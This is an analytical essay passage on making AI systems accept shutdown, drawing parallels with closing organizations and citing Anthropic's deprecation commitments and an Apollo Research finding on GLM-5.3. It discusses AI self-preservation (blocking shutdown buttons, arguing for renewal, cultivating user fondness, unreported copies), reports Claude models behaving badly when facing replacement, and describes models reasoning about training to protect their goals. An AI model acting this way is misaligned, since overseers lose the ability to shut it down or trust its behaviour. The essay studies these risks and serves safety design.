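Neither Soares and colleagues nor the later authors compare AI with organizations that close, so the parallels in this table are inferences. Some of the AI measures come from published proposals. One is already policy at the AI company Anthropic, which announced it in November 2025 in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*.

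| What organizations use | AI counterpart | Source of the AI measure |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustion of money | A fixed budget of computing or time | Inference, though Goldstein and Robinson define shutdown by computing use |
| Legal triggers | Permissions that lapse unless people renew them | Inference |
| Commitment to closing | Trained preferences | Thornley, and Goldstein and Robinson |
| Severance pay | Keeping retired models and recording their preferences | Anthropic, which doesn't call it severance |

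Developers could give an agent a budget of, for example, 1,000 hours of computing and let it stop when the hours run out. Goldstein and Robinson come closest to this when they suggest defining shutdown as computing use below a threshold. An agent that has used up its computing, like a foundation that has spent its endowment, can continue only if it finds more, and it might be able to rent some if it can sell its services online. A budget works best when somebody the agent can't influence controls the meter and the agent has no way to earn or hold money.

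**Permissions that lapse.** An agent's passwords and access keys could expire every month unless several people renewed them. The agent would then stop if everyone forgot about it, whereas a shutdown button works only if somebody remembers to press it. This protects against people who are careless or slow to act, but it doesn't change the agent's incentive to stay on. The fact-finding agent still gains 35 facts by doing so, whether it has to block a button or obtain a signature. Expiry helps against an agent that tries to stay on only if forging a renewal, or persuading people to grant one, is harder than blocking a button.

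The people who sign renewals are likely to be a bigger weakness. State legislators usually renew agencies, and a company that earns money from an AI agent will want to renew it too, so the company's managers shouldn't be the only people who can. If the agent can talk to the people who decide, it can also argue for its own renewal.

Soares and colleagues think it unwise to build a system that "wants to resist its creators but cannot". A sunset clause puts a licensing board in a similar position, since the board may badly want to continue but can't without a legislative vote. Legislatures can tolerate this because the board isn't smarter than they are, and usually the worst it can do is bring its license holders to a hearing. The comparison is therefore most useful for AI agents about as capable as a licensing board.

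Like an insincere trustee, an AI system might only appear to accept its ending during training. Højmark and Newman (2026), of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, report some evidence in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that current models can do part of the reasoning this would take. While reading transcripts of ordinary tests of the language model GLM-5.3, they noticed that it occasionally reasoned about how its actions would shape future models, although nothing in the tests mentioned training. It might consider, for example, that a bad action now could be reinforced and make similar actions more likely later.

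A model with bad goals would need this kind of reasoning to behave well during training so that training didn't change its goals. In the examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to protect goals it thought its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman guess that the habit came from elaborate reasoning about how to earn reward during training.

Their finding concerns training, not shutdown, and it doesn't show that GLM-5.3 would resist either. But it makes a model's behavior in training weaker evidence of how it will behave later. If a model can work out that pressing a button in training will affect what its developers do to it next, a thousand obedient presses don't prove that it will accept shutdown. Højmark and Newman therefore want researchers to study models throughout training, not only at the end. It's also not obvious how an AI system could prove its sincerity with an act as hard to reverse as a foundation's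 binding grants.

**Severance.** Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of models it uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. (The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with them and suitable computers can run the model again.) It also interviews each model before retirement and records any preferences about future models, without promising to act on them. One reason it gives is safety, since a model may be less likely to behave badly if retirement concerns it less. It also cites users' attachment to old models, research, and the possibility that models have experiences that matter morally.

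In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was generally neutral about its retirement but asked Anthropic to standardize the interviews and give users more support, and the company did both. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that paying users can still talk to Claude Opus 3, which retired on January 5, 2026, and that the company gave the model a newsletter for weekly essays after it asked for somewhere to share its "musings and reflections".

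In Soares and colleagues' model, these measures raise the shutdown payoff. They can help without raising it by exactly the right amount, as long as interfering lowers the AI's payoff. But severance changes an employee's behavior only if she values the money and expects to receive it, and it is hard to know whether an AI values what it is promised or expects to get it. Anthropic acknowledges that a model's answers may depend on how much it trusts the company and believes the interview is genuine. Anthropic's promise to keep the weights also lasts only as long as the company does, so it has the same weakness as severance from an employer that is about to close.

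Opus 3's treatment could also create a bad incentive. Anthropic kept Opus 3 available partly because users loved it, and doesn't promise to do the same for other models. If popular models stay available and unpopular ones don't, a model that wanted to continue would have a reason to make users fond of it.

These retirements are more like putting an agency's staff on indefinite leave than dissolving the agency, because a model whose weights are in storage can come back. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* says the company hopes to make past models publicly available again. The possibility of return probably makes retirement easier for a model to accept, but this kind of retirement would be a poor way to deal with a dangerous one.

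### What organizations have that an AI system may lack

The people who close an organization outlive it, so someone can pay them to let it end. An AI system has no separate members to pay, and if its only goal is to win chess games, a reward after shutdown is worth nothing to it.

An AI with goals for the wider world, such as curing a disease, might still accept shutdown if a better system took over, much as Atlantic left its aims to its fellowships. In Anthropic's tests, some Claude models have behaved badly when they faced replacement, and they objected more when the new model didn't share their values.

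This suggests that a promise about the successor might sometimes matter more than a promise about the retired model. But people will often want to replace an AI system because they dislike its values, and in those cases they can't offer it a successor that shares those values.

Outsiders also often decide when an organization closes, as they did with the Resolution Trust Corporation. People outside an AI system likewise decide whether to shut it down, but that protects them only if the system can't change their decision or stop them from carrying it out. A fund manager who can extend a fund's term usually does, and an AI that controls its own servers is in an even stronger position because it doesn't need to persuade a committee of investors.

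Finally, courts and the people an organization depends on enforce its closure. If trustees refused to wind up a foundation that had to close, a judge could replace them and a bank could freeze the accounts. Even without a court order, an organization can act only through people, and most employees stop coming to work when the pay stops. A court can also order a company to shut down an AI system, which is enough while the company controls the system. But if copies were running on machines whose owners didn't know about them, the court would have nobody to give the order to.

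These precedents are more useful for designing the arrangements around an AI system than for giving it the right preferences. They provide decades of evidence about how renewals become automatic and how managers who stand to gain from an extension get one. They are much less informative about an agent that can rewrite its own software or think faster than its supervisors. An AI company could apply most of these lessons now by deciding, before a system is in use, who can extend its operation and who will take over its work.

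### Copies and the systems that remain

A successor entity usually takes over in public, under a law that lists its duties, but an AI system could create a successor in minutes without telling anyone. That would also make it unclear what a shutdown had ended. If someone stops one of 100 running copies of a model, the model has lost very little, and if it cares only about its goal, the other 99 can continue the work. Goldstein and Robinson warn that a shutdown-seeking AI that regarded every copy as itself might try to destroy the world to make sure all of them were off.

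Thornley's reply about copies is reasonable when an agent reproduces itself exactly, but weaker when people change the agent. Companies keep retraining models and releasing new versions, much as new trustees replace old ones, and each round of training could weaken a preference instilled by an earlier one. Developers would have to test for that preference again after each round.

Developers may not have much reason to build AI that accepts shutdown. A system that stops readily, or spends part of its time looking for ways to be shut down, is less valuable to a customer than one that keeps working. Goldstein and Robinson call this kind of disadvantage a "safety tax", and warn that even a few developers who refuse to accept it could create serious risks. They suggest using shutdown-seeking systems only while testing the development process and then releasing systems with other goals, but the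 released systems would no longer switch themselves off if they became dangerous.

Selection could favor resistance even if no developer wanted it. Suppose 100 systems are running, of which 90 accept shutdown and 10 successfully resist it, and each year people try to switch off half of the systems still running. If nobody adds new systems or finds another way to stop the ones that resist, after four years only about 6 of the 90 will be left, along with all 10 that resist. Nearly two-thirds of the remaining systems will then be ones that resist shutdown, up from one-tenth at the start.
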